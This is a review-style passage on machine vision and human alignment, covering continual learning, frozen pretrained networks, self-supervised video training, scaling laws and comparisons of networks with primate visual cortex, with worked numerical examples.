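One explanation for forgetting is that training on the old task concentrates each layer's weights in a few strong directions. The new task's signals pass forwards through these layers and its error signals pass backwards, and the layers push both towards those same directions. The resulting updates therefore fall where they most easily damage performance on the old task. The effect requires at least two layers and grows with depth.

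Gradient projection methods remove the part of an update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. In the example, this means moving only along (1, −1), which takes the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1) and solves both tasks. In real networks, existing versions reduced α from about 1,000 to about 100, because they restrict only the forward signals. Peng and colleagues added a restriction on the backward signals. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, this raised the final accuracy of one such method from 82.9% to 90.3% and cut forgetting from 10.7 points to 0.9. Researchers usually give these methods the task label of each test image, so the figures can't be compared with DUCA's.

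Forgetting resembles an adversarial attack in that a small change does great damage because it follows sensitive directions that a random change would almost always miss. But an attacker searches for those directions on purpose and alters the image, while training on a new task alters the weights and isn't meant to harm the old skill. Training also does much less damage than it could, because about 90% of the update misses the most sensitive directions.

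The theory behind the explanation covers only linear networks at the first step of the new task, with new data made by randomly rotating the old. Peng and colleagues suggest that methods from research on adversarial attacks could reduce forgetting, but leave this to future work. They did not test whether adversarially trained networks forget less, and such networks might not, because a network can be robust to changes in its input pixels but still fragile when its weights change.

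### Freezing a large pretrained network

The simplest way to protect old weights is to freeze them. Engineers take a large network already trained on millions of images and train only a simple classifier on its features. A basic version averages the features of each category's training images and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Learning a new category adds one average and leaves the others unchanged.

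A slightly better classifier, ridge regression, can also learn in stages without losing anything. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, explain that it needs only two running totals. For each image with features x and target y, the program adds the products of every pair of features to a table G, and the products of features and target to a list H. The best weights are then

W = (G + λI)⁻¹ H

where I is the identity matrix and the small constant λ discourages large weights. In the two-weight example, the old task contributes the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) to G and (2, 2) to H. The new task adds (1, 0) and (0, 0) to G and (3, 0) to H. The totals are (2, 1) and (1, 1) for G and (5, 2) for H, and with λ = 0 the formula gives (3, −1), which solves both tasks. The order of the tasks makes no difference to a sum, so the result is the same as training on everything at once.

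But the frozen features may not suit the new categories. AnaCP adds a layer that pushes similar categories apart, and also calculates that layer's weights by formula. With a strong pretrained network, Momeni and colleagues matched the accuracy of joint training, in which a network learns all the tasks together. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method that reached the same accuracy with no trainable weights.

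These results make DUCA's gains look small. According to *Unlocking Patch-Level Features for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), a frozen CLIP that matches images to category names, with no further training, classifies 71.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. DUCA reached 54.3% with its larger buffer, and even the ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once reached only 70.6%. CLIP is a much larger network that had seen hundreds of millions of captioned images, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method learns better, but it matters to an engineer choosing between them.

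Frozen networks also work on images other than everyday photographs. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) tested a small classifier on top of a frozen network trained on skin images. On three sets of skin-lesion images, the classifier beat the reference methods meant to mark the upper limit on performance.

Fine distinctions are harder for the frozen CLIP, which identified 76.4% of car models but only 17.2% of aircraft models. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) pairs a frozen network with a branch adapted to the new images. This improved accuracy by 20 points on cars and 6 on aircraft over a method that relies on ridge regression. On a set of scene photographs, accuracy held at 89.5% over a long sequence of tasks.

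A frozen network may also have already been trained on the "new" categories. To avoid this, *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) used a network trained on only 611 ImageNet categories, after its makers had removed the 389 that resembled the test categories. This is hard to do for CLIP, because its training captions cover almost every common object. CLIP's scores on CIFAR-100 therefore show that continual learning is often unnecessary for familiar objects, but they are weak evidence of how well a system would learn something truly new.

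### Would human-aligned features help?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested continual learning with features aligned to human similarity judgments or brain recordings. The closest, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026), uses written descriptions of the categories. A frozen language model turns each description into a vector, and an extra loss makes the similarities between images match those between the descriptions of their categories. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, this raised plain replay from 44.8% to 54.8%, but it improved ER-ACE, which started at 65.2%, by only 1.2 points.

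The loss has the same form as losses that match a network to human judgments, so the result is a reason to try human data. But category descriptions contain no direct information about how people see.

It would be easy to test whether human judgments help a frozen network. Engineers could replace the network with a version trained with AligNet, keep the same classifier and compare final accuracies. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet improved most one-shot results, which is some reason to expect a gain. Frozen networks most need help with fine distinctions such as aircraft models, but the gain would probably be smallest there because the THINGS judgments are least useful for such distinctions.

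It is harder to predict what would happen if the network kept learning. Human-aligned features might need to change less for each new task, or the new task might overwrite the alignment along with everything else the network had learned. To find out, researchers would have to measure both accuracy and agreement with people after every task.

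## Self-supervised learning and other objectives that produce human-like representations

Many of the large networks that engineers freeze for continual learning were trained on captions or unlabelled images rather than category labels, so the training task alone determined which images they represent as similar. The choice of task therefore adds an inductive bias, and people's visual experience suggests ways to choose it better.

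### Matching views and predicting what is hidden

In contrastive learning, the network compares an image, the anchor, with an altered copy of it, the positive. The usual alterations are cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. Other images in the same batch act as negatives. If z is the anchor's representation, z⁺ the positive's and z₁, z₂ and so on the negatives', the loss is

L = −log [ exp(z · z⁺) / (exp(z · z⁺) + Σ exp(z · zₙ)) ]

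The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates. It has the same form as Zheng and colleagues' formula for odd-one-out choices. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 3 to the positive and 1 and 0 to two negatives. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.72 and 1, so the probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the similarity to the positive were only 1, the probability would be 0.42 and the loss 0.86. Training therefore brings the two versions of the image together and moves the other images away.

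*Towards aligning artificial and biological vision systems with self-supervised representation learning* (Parthasarathy, 2024) describes two weaknesses of contrastive learning. First, a negative may show the same kind of object as the anchor, so the loss can push the representations of two dogs apart. Second, the image alterations teach the network what to ignore, and the standard ones may be too aggressive to match what people ignore. For example, the smallest crops cover only 8% of the image.

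Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested whether networks and people ignore the same differences between images. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network's representation of the image almost matched its representation of a chosen photograph. Then they asked people whether the resulting image looked more like the photograph or the original noise. People chose the photograph 5% of the time when the network was a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ImageNet labels, and 99.5% of the time when it was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

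Nanda and colleagues compared many training recipes, using an automatic measure of visual similarity in place of human judgments. Networks that combined contrastive learning with adversarial alterations matched this measure most closely, although they usually classified images less accurately than networks trained on labels. When the researchers searched for images that shared a representation but looked as different as possible, however, almost every network scored close to zero.

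The main alternative to contrastive learning is prediction. The network sees part of an image or video and predicts the rest. A simple version minimises

‖P(visible part) − T(hidden part)‖²

where P is the prediction and T is the representation of the hidden part. A network that gave every input the same representation would predict perfectly and learn nothing. To avoid this, T often comes from a slowly changing average of the network, much like DUCA's slow memory. As a reviewer of *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* noted, prediction needs neither negatives nor hand-picked alterations.

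The human brain also appears to predict what it will see. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reviews evidence that the brain represents a moving object's next position before the signal from the eye arrives, and that higher visual areas predict further into the future than lower ones.

### Learning from video with attention

People learn from a continuous stream of images, in which objects turn, move and change size. Infants use motion to work out which parts belong to one object. Parthasarathy cites a 2005 experiment in which Cox and colleagues changed an object while people's eyes were moving towards it. This disrupted people's ability to recognise the object at different positions, which suggests that they learn what an object looks like in different places by linking what they see before and after an eye movement. Two frames of a video imitate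 this change of view better than random crops of an image, which imitate it only crudely.

VITO, a method from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) used the contrastive loss above, but took the anchor and the positive from different moments of the same 2.56-second clip, and the negatives from other videos. They still altered the frames, but every crop covered at least 40% of the frame, because a tiny crop of a busy scene may miss the object.

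A clip also contains many things that don't stay in view. If a dog runs down a street, a parked car in one frame may be gone from the next. VITO therefore adds a small attention module that gives each location in the frame a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network represents the frame by the weighted average of its features. Weighting the dog more heavily makes the two frames easier to match and easier to tell from other videos, so the module learns to pick out stable and distinctive content. It does this at two levels of the network, one coarser than the other.

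The choice of videos mattered too. Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for 5,000 clips for each ImageNet category and discarded those in which an ImageNet classifier could not find the object, which left about 1.18 million of the 5 million clips. They trained VITO without labels, but the classifier that filtered the clips had learned from ImageNet's human labels.

The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The first column gives accuracy on the clearest video frame, and the second gives accuracy on frames up to ten steps away from it. The last column gives error consistency with people on drawings and on restyled, blurred and noisy images, on a scale where 1 is the level at which people agree with one another.

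| Training | Clearest frame (%) | Nearby frames (%) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 67.7 | 52.4 | 0.329 |
| Contrastive, photographs only | 64.7 | 50.0 | 0.335 |
| Restyled photographs | 68.4 | 51.7 | 0.330 |
| Adversarial training | 65.2 | 51.6 | 0.389 |
| VITO | 70.6 | 57.2 | 0.422 |

VITO also lost less accuracy than the others under simulated fog, motion blur and poor focus, and its advantage over the network trained on labels reached about ten points at the highest severity. None of these tests included adversarial attacks. Part of the gain in error consistency may come from accuracy, since VITO's accuracy on these images was the closest to people's and error consistency tends to be higher between observers of similar accuracy.

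VITO's attention maps correlated at 0.477 with maps of the regions that people mark as useful for recognising an object. Fel and colleagues' harmonized network, which was trained on such maps, reached 0.455. The comparison is slightly uneven because VITO's map comes from its attention weights and the harmonized network's from gradients. CLIP, which also has attention weights, reached 0.418.

It is unclear how much of this comes from motion. Ordinary contrastive training on single frames from the filtered clips gave better features for segmenting images into objects than training on frames from standard video collections, but worse features than training on ImageNet photographs. Parthasarathy concluded from further tests that VITO's gains in robustness and likeness to people require content that changes over time. Drawing both frames from clips half as long lowered the segmentation score by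 one point.

### Children's video and rotating objects

VITO's clips show a far wider range of things than any child sees. In 2020 Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks without labels on video from cameras that three young children had worn on their heads. This footage shows the same few homes repeatedly, from a child's height, and follows the child's interests. The networks still learned useful high-level visual representations, even though the learning method had no built-in knowledge about objects. This shows that limited, repetitive experience can be enough to learn useful features, but features that are good for recognition need not be human-like.

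First-person video can also work badly as training data. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested R3M, a ResNet-50 trained on a large collection of such video by matching frames over time and matching clips with descriptions. It classified only 13% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and its error consistency with people was 0.054. They suggest that the collection contains too few of the objects in the test. Children's experience may be useful partly because people name and point out the objects that matter, which a camera alone doesn't capture. Lu and colleagues' developmental diet raised shape bias in two self-supervised methods, so a human-like viewing history can also help with still images.

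In *Ecological data and objectives align deep neural network representations with humans*, Thomas Serre's group used image sequences of three-dimensional objects to train networks on the structure of large collections of objects seen across space and time. The networks' representations changed smoothly as an object rotated in depth, and predicted both people's decisions and reaction times on standard images from psychology experiments.

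If the front and side of a chair are anchor and positive, a contrastive loss rewards a network for giving them the same representation, which discards the chair's orientation. A representation that changes smoothly as the chair turns keeps that information, which a person needs to sit down. It could also explain why people take longer to match two views of an object the further it has turned between them.

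### Predictive video models and monkey IT

Networks that learn only from photographs can miss part of how the monkey brain responds to video. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from 131 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques that watched 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on still images predicted the early responses (about 90 to 180 milliseconds) well but the late ones (about 480 to 570 milliseconds) much less well. Networks trained on video did modestly better on the late responses, but simple recurrence didn't help.

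They then replaced everything in the videos with random pixels that moved as the original object had. Any single frame looks like noise, so only motion reveals the object. They trained a decoder on the natural videos to read the direction of motion from neural activity or from a network's features, and tested it on the noise videos. The decoder still worked on IT activity, but its accuracy fell to chance for every type of network, including the video networks. These networks seemed to track changes in the appearance of objects instead of motion itself.

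In August 2026, Kar published a wider comparison, *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*. It covered people, macaque IT, networks trained to recognise objects or actions, divide images into parts or estimate motion, and world models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will develop. Most video recognition networks again did badly when appearance changed and motion stayed the same. The world models handled this change well and also matched IT more closely than any other kind of video network.

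No network reproduced how the brain's response develops over time. Early activity in IT mostly reflects what an object looks like, while later activity represents its motion independently of its appearance. A network could score well on average across the whole response and still lack this change, so Kar treats the gradual addition of motion to object representations as a missing principle.

Other experiments also favour prediction. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* compares image and video networks with monkey neurons in the ventral stream and in the dorsal stream, which processes motion and location. Networks trained to predict missing parts of natural videos best matched both streams and human behaviour. In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar used videos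 of camouflaged animals. People judged an animal's position and size better when it moved. Several video networks, but no image networks, showed the same improvement, and the networks that best matched IT came closest to people.

Learning by prediction doesn't teach a network everything people know about moving objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examines V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. The test measures how often the network's predictions imply that a moving object is still there after it disappears from view while the rest of the scene stays visible. In one large version, this share fell from 92% at first to zero after 0.27 seconds. The largest version did little better, as its share fell from 98% to 17% over the same interval.

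Retraining only the predictor, with masks that hid parts of the video for some of the time, extended the limit to 1.1 seconds for moving objects and to the end of the test for stationary ones. But after 0.8 seconds, 77% of the predictions for moving objects implied that the object had stopped, and only 18% implied that it was still moving. What a network learns about hidden objects depends heavily on which parts of the video are hidden during training.

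*Time Blindness* (2025) uses videos whose single frames look like noise and whose objects appear only through motion, much like the noise videos in the monkey experiments. V-JEPA 2 also failed here, as did DINOv3, a self-supervised image network, with neither learning to separate two classes of these videos. They had only 1,000 videos for training and validation, so longer training might have worked. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every predictive network has the robustness that Kar found in world models.

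### Straighter paths through representation space

Prediction would be easier if a network represented change simply. Each frame of a video is a point in representation space, and the whole video is a path. If x₁, x₂, x₃ are the representations of successive frames, the steps between them are v₂ = x₂ − x₁ and v₃ = x₃ − x₂. The curvature at that moment is the angle between the steps:

c = arccos [ (v₂ · v₃) / (‖v₂‖ ‖v₃‖) ]

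The curvature of the video is the average angle. If every angle is zero, the path is straight, and the next frame lies one more step in the same direction.

When a white dot crosses three black pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The steps between frames are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between these steps is 120°. Repeating the last step would give (0, −1, 2), which isn't a possible picture. If a representation recorded only the dot's position, its values would be 1, 2 and 3, the path would be straight, and repeating the last step would give 4.

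In 2019 Hénaff and colleagues found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixels. Filters like those in V1 also straightened the paths, but AlexNet did not. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked for the same effect in many more networks. In ordinary networks trained to recognise objects, the paths were more curved in the final representations than in pixels. Self-supervised training with DINO made little difference, though it made the paths somewhat straighter in one vision transformer.

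Adversarial training reduced the curvature of networks' video representations in every comparison, and in most cases to below that of the pixels. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images, those that straightened videos most also kept the most accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave more consistent predictions from one frame to the next, even on videos unlike its training images. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not straighten videos, so straightening isn't a general sign of robustness. V1-like components straightened representations in the early layers, but not always in the later ones.

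Straightness did not help in networks that predict the next frame, which is surprising given the argument for it. But these networks have to output pictures, and the frames of a video follow curved paths in pixel space. A network that predicts representations, such as V-JEPA 2, does not have to output pictures. The networks in the study are several years old, so it is unclear whether current world models straighten videos more than networks trained on photographs do.

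### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Contrastive learning treats every image as its own category, and ImageNet training uses 1,000. Young children start with much broader distinctions, such as living and non-living. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested whether broad distinctions are enough, using labels that they computed instead of collecting:

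1. Take a trained network, such as CLIP or AlexNet, and calculate its representation of every ImageNet training image.
2. Find the principal components of these representations.
3. Divide the images at the median of the first component, so that half get the label "high" and half "low".
4. Do the same for the next component, and so on. Three components give 2³ = 8 combinations of high and low, which become the categories.

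They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these labels, using between 2 and 64 categories. A label with eight options carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a label with 1,000. With eight categories, each contained about 160,000 images on average. The architecture, images and training recipe were the same as for a network trained on the 1,000 ordinary labels.

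Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with recordings from monkey IT, scans of human visual cortex and the THINGS odd-one-out judgments. With as few as eight categories, the networks matched high-level visual cortex in both species at least as well as the 1,000-category network did. They matched people's similarity judgments much better than the 1,000-category network, and better than every other network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more images.

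The result doesn't depend on RSA alone, since a method that fits weights to the brain scans gave a similar pattern. Coarse training also arranged the images differently rather than simply discarding detail, since reducing the 1,000-category network to its main components did not reproduce the coarse networks' match to the brain.

The kind of category matters more than the number of categories. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on labels derived from raw pixels, which grouped images by properties such as brightness and contrast, and these networks matched the brain less well than a network with random weights. Labels based on a few hand-made semantic distinctions worked, as did labels from the upper levels of a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns.

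Muttenthaler and colleagues' distinction between local and global structure suggests why networks trained on coarse labels can score well on THINGS. The THINGS judgments mostly test global structure, which coarse labels teach. Training on eight categories does little to teach a network how a husky differs from a malamute, and a high THINGS score wouldn't show whether it had learned this.

### Learning to learn

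Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, propose that human representations have the form they do because people constantly face new tasks and must learn them from a few examples. Depending on the task, an apple can matter as something red, as a fruit or as something to throw. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, makes the same demand of a network by training it on thousands of small tasks instead of one.

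The tasks came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity using many units, few of which are active at once. Applied to CLIP, it gave units for concepts such as fabric items, small animals or things in a kitchen. Each unit defined a task whose positive examples were the images that activated it.

A transformer then saw a sequence of images for one task. For each image, it predicted whether the image was a positive example and how strongly the image activated the unit, then received the correct answer with the next image. It had to infer the rule from these answers, without being told the task. The image features came from one of four frozen networks, and the transformer could change them only by a linear map. For the tests, Demircan and colleagues kept that map and discarded the rest of the transformer, so any gain comes from linearly transforming features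 that the frozen network already had. AligNet's teacher uses the same kind of map, but fitted to human judgments.

The mapped features predicted people's THINGS choices better than the original features for all four networks, with very strong statistical evidence (a probability above 0.99) each time. The same held for 11 of 12 comparisons on the Levels judgments, which include triplets from a single category. This is encouraging because THINGS data help least with fine distinctions.

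In two further experiments, people learned to sort images by a hidden rule, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen, or to choose the more rewarding of two images. Demircan and colleagues gave a simple learning program the same feedback and checked how well it predicted each choice people made. The mapped features improved the predictions for all four networks on the sorting task, but for only two on the reward task, DINOv3 and a network trained to fill in missing patches.

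Several controls show which parts of the method matter:

- A network trained on the same tasks, but with a separate fixed output for each one, never had to work out a rule. It matched people less well in most comparisons.
- Tasks built from CLIP's raw activity, in which each unit mixes several concepts, generally worked less well than tasks built from single concepts.
- Tasks from an earlier layer of CLIP, which represents textures and parts of objects, also worked less well.

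The mapped features better predicted brain scans of three people who viewed 8,740 THINGS images, in areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The separate-output control again did worse, but the choice of tasks made no consistent difference to these predictions. The pressure to learn new rules seems to matter for both brain and behaviour, while the kind of rule seems to matter mainly for behaviour.

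### Are human judgments necessary?

Neither method trained on the human judgments used to test it, so such judgments aren't necessary for improving a network's agreement with people. Human knowledge still entered by other routes, since CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, meta-learning took all its concepts from CLIP, and AlexNet learned from ImageNet's labels. The strongest evidence that networks don't need labels or captions is that Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with categories derived from DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Even those images were photographs that people had taken, usually with one object in the centre.

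Training with language may make networks categorise more like people than training on images alone. *Visual Categorization* (2026) compared monkeys, people and many networks on categorisation tasks, and found that monkeys behaved most like networks trained only on images, while people behaved most like networks trained to match images with language. This fits poorly with the finding that training on coarse image labels beats CLIP on human similarity. However, the tests differ, and a network could have a human-like overall arrangement of objects and still draw the boundaries between categories as a monkey does.

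Human judgments also contain information that networks cannot learn directly from these objectives, such as how often people disagree about a triplet, which is part of AligNet's training target. Comparing AligNet, coarse labels and meta-learning on the same starting network would show how much the human data add, if the tests covered fine distinctions and ordinary recognition as well as THINGS.

Researchers would still need human data to choose between objectives. Labels from pixels and labels from CLIP are equally coarse and easy to compute, and only a comparison with people and brains revealed that just one of the two kinds produces human-like representations.

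## More data or more built-in structure

Engineers can give a network a human-like bias through its architecture, training images or training task. Most recent progress in AI has instead come from training larger networks on more data and letting them learn structure from the data.

### The case for scale

The best-known argument for this approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper, so much more of it becomes available within a few years. Researchers tend to plan projects as if it were fixed, which makes adding knowledge seem like the only way to improve a program. The built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress later stalls, partly because the knowledge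 complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first looked for edges or simple solid shapes, then replaced these methods with networks that build in only convolution and a few other assumptions. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

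Later results fit this pattern. The vision transformer, introduced a year after Sutton's essay, dropped most of the built-in structure of convolution and overtook convolutional networks when trained on enough images. In continual learning, a large pretrained network with no further training beat the brain-inspired method DUCA by 17 points on CIFAR-100.

Sutton also expects the pattern to continue, because objects, space and symmetry are endlessly complicated and no list of human ideas about them will be complete. He concludes that designers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity.

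The vision example is less one-sided than the others, because convolution, which is still used, is itself built-in structure that engineers took from models of visual cortex. The argument is also about computation, which helps a learner only if there is data to learn from. A Go program can generate as many training games as needed by playing against itself, but no one can produce photographs of a rare disease that way.

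### The case for structure

People learn to see with far fewer examples than networks need. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images. A child who saw one captioned image every ten seconds, for 12 hours a day, would need about 250 years to see them all. Michael Bonner, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told SciTechDaily that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data and computing while "humans learn to see using very little data". He suggested that evolution may have settled on the brain's design for a good reason.

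*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* distinguishes two ways a visual system can adapt to its surroundings: evolution can hardcode knowledge, or the individual can learn. Convolution is hardcoded knowledge. It helps a network generalise from small datasets and to cases the data don't cover. For example, a convolutional network that has seen dogs only in the middle of the picture can still detect a dog's ear in a corner.

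Children get very few labels and captions, but it is less clear that they get little raw visual data, since they have years of continuous, moving visual input. Although this input is repetitive, the networks that Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained on children's head-camera video still learned useful features from it.

### A prior as extra data

A simple calculation shows when built-in knowledge matters. Suppose a buyer wants to know the average weight of the apples in an orchard. The buyer expects the average to be m, and trusts this expectation as much as k weighed apples. After weighing n apples with an average of x̄, the buyer's best estimate is

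(k · m + n · x̄) / (n + k)

The expectation, or prior, therefore has a weight of k/(n + k) after n apples. If k is 1,000, that weight is 91% after 100 apples, 50% after 1,000 and 0.1% after 1,000,000.

The next table gives the typical error in grams if individual apples vary with a standard deviation of 20 grams.

| Apples weighed | Weight of prior | Error with no prior | Error with a correct prior | Error with a prior 10 g too high |
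|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

With 100 apples, a correct prior makes the estimate 11 times as accurate, and a wrong one makes it much worse than no prior. With a million apples, the prior hardly matters. By this calculation, both sides are right, the advocates of built-in structure when data are scarce and the advocates of more data when they are plentiful. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that convolution helped only when images were relatively scarce, as a good prior would.

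Some built-in structure, however, keeps its full weight no matter how much data the network sees. VOneNet's V1 filters stay frozen during training, which corresponds to an infinite k in the formula, so training can't correct any mistakes in their design.

### When more of the same data doesn't help

The calculation also assumes that the weighed apples come from the orchard the buyer cares about. If they come from another orchard, where apples are 30 grams heavier on average, the estimate will be off by about 30 grams whether the buyer weighed a thousand apples or a billion.

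Object recognition has the same problem. Let A be the rule "label by shape" and B the rule "label by texture". Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after training:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

In ordinary photographs, an elephant has both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on texture predict the labels equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two rules is then 1, however many photographs there are. A learner that starts out favouring texture by 3 to 1 will still favour it by 3 to 1 after training, and this inductive bias will lead it to call a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

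Larger datasets are usually more varied, though, which is the best argument for scale. Images from the web include drawings, toys and statues, whose texture is misleading. Suppose one image in 10,000 is like this, and that rule A gives its label a probability of 0.9 and rule B a probability of 0.3. Each such image triples the odds in favour of shape. A million images contain about 100 of them, enough for an ideal learner to settle on shape. A real network learns by reducing its average error, so it may learn little from a cue that matters for only 0.01% of its images.

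The evidence on unusual inputs is mixed. In Kato and colleagues' comparison, training on images with text made networks more human-like, but not at recognising overall shape. The robustness that networks gain from adversarial training increases only slowly with scale.

### Scaling laws for matching brains and behaviour

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions to test whether scale makes networks more like primates (*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*). They varied the architecture, size and number of training images, from one per category to all of ImageNet or ecoset. They scored each network on Brain-Score benchmarks for V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on a benchmark that compares which objects networks and primates confuse, with 1 as the best possible score.

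They fitted these curves, where C is the training computation in units of 10^13 operations:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^−0.06

brain areas: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^−0.16

The match to behaviour keeps rising towards 1, while the match to the brain levels off at 0.48. But the behavioural score rises so slowly that halving its remaining distance to 1 takes 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation. The score also closely follows a network's accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes.

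Adding images improved the match to the brain more than adding weights did. When networks were enlarged using the full datasets, the match approached a limit of 0.44. When images were added, it approached 0.46 on ImageNet and 0.48 on ecoset. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that ten times the computation should go towards about five times as many images and only twice as many weights. For adversarial robustness, by contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the numbers of images and weights should grow at about the same rate.

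The content of the images also mattered. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more categories stayed close to the same curve, while those trained only on photographs of places fell below it. Training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

Architecture acted much like a prior, mattering less as the training data grew. ResNets and other fully convolutional networks already matched neurons fairly well before any training, and the recurrent CORnet-S did well with few images. Vision transformers started lower and needed many more images. With enough data, all the architectures reached similar scores, and replacing the labels with self-supervised training didn't raise the maximum.

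Other work also suggests that architecture matters less than one might expect. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures on human brain scans for 62 object images in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, and all nine predicted the brain responses well after training and fitting. Avitan and Golan's model recovery test showed that fitting can hide real differences between networks, so this result is weak evidence that the networks are equally brain-like. But Mahner and colleagues note in a survey of earlier work that, once other factors are controlled, training data and objective often matter more than architecture or scale for the match with both brains and behaviour.

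The limit of 0.48 is extrapolated from certain kinds of network and from monkey recordings. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Meta's study of DINOv3, is the main evidence that scale can do more. Network size, amount of training and type of image each affected the similarity to human brain recordings, and the largest networks trained on the most human-centred photographs came closest. The networks came to resemble early sensory areas first, and late and prefrontal areas only after considerably more training. Those late areas also expand most during human development. Brain-Score's four areas don't include them, so a plateau in its scores doesn't rule out gains in other areas.

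### Are recent networks drifting away from primate vision?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reported in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* that networks on Brain-Score became better at predicting IT neurons as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks were worse at predicting the neurons.

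Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks from a public library against recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Of these networks, 111 classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as people, and four did better. The turning point was TResNet, a network from around 2020. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, matched inferotemporal cortex (IT) no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

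As networks became more accurate, their match to the image regions that people rely on also peaked and then fell. Fel and colleagues had found that this match declined with accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in their maps of these regions, while more accurate networks used features such as background textures or written labels in the photograph.

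Yet Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that as networks have become more accurate, their recognition decisions, including their patterns of errors, have become more like people's. Gokce and Schrimpf's curves are consistent with this. A network can increasingly give the same answers as people while using different evidence to reach them.

The reversal doesn't prove that scale is the cause. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data matched IT better, but among the more accurate ones, neither the number of weights, nor the architecture, nor the variety of training data explained the differences in match. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend lines through the networks with the best match at each level of accuracy, so a few networks determine the slope.

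Linsley and colleagues would keep networks large and change what they learn from, although the results might seem to favour brain-like architectures. For example, they would generate artificial scenes that a network can view from different angles over time, as an infant does. Recurrence and feedback are hard to run efficiently on the chips that train large networks, and may turn out to be unnecessary. In their earlier experiments, harmonization improved the match to IT, which shows that training can bring a standard architecture back towards primate vision.

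Linsley and colleagues named GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 2, all from 2024, as the frontier models of their time, but they compared neurons with networks from the public model library. None of the studies described here compares the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 with neurons. Outside researchers can't record a model's internal activity if its maker keeps the weights private. They can still compare its answers with people's, and scale has helped most on that kind of test.

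### Do large networks converge on one representation?

If all large networks ended up with the same representation, and the brain had that representation too, engineers would not need to copy the brain. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the first part in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the lively debate that followed.

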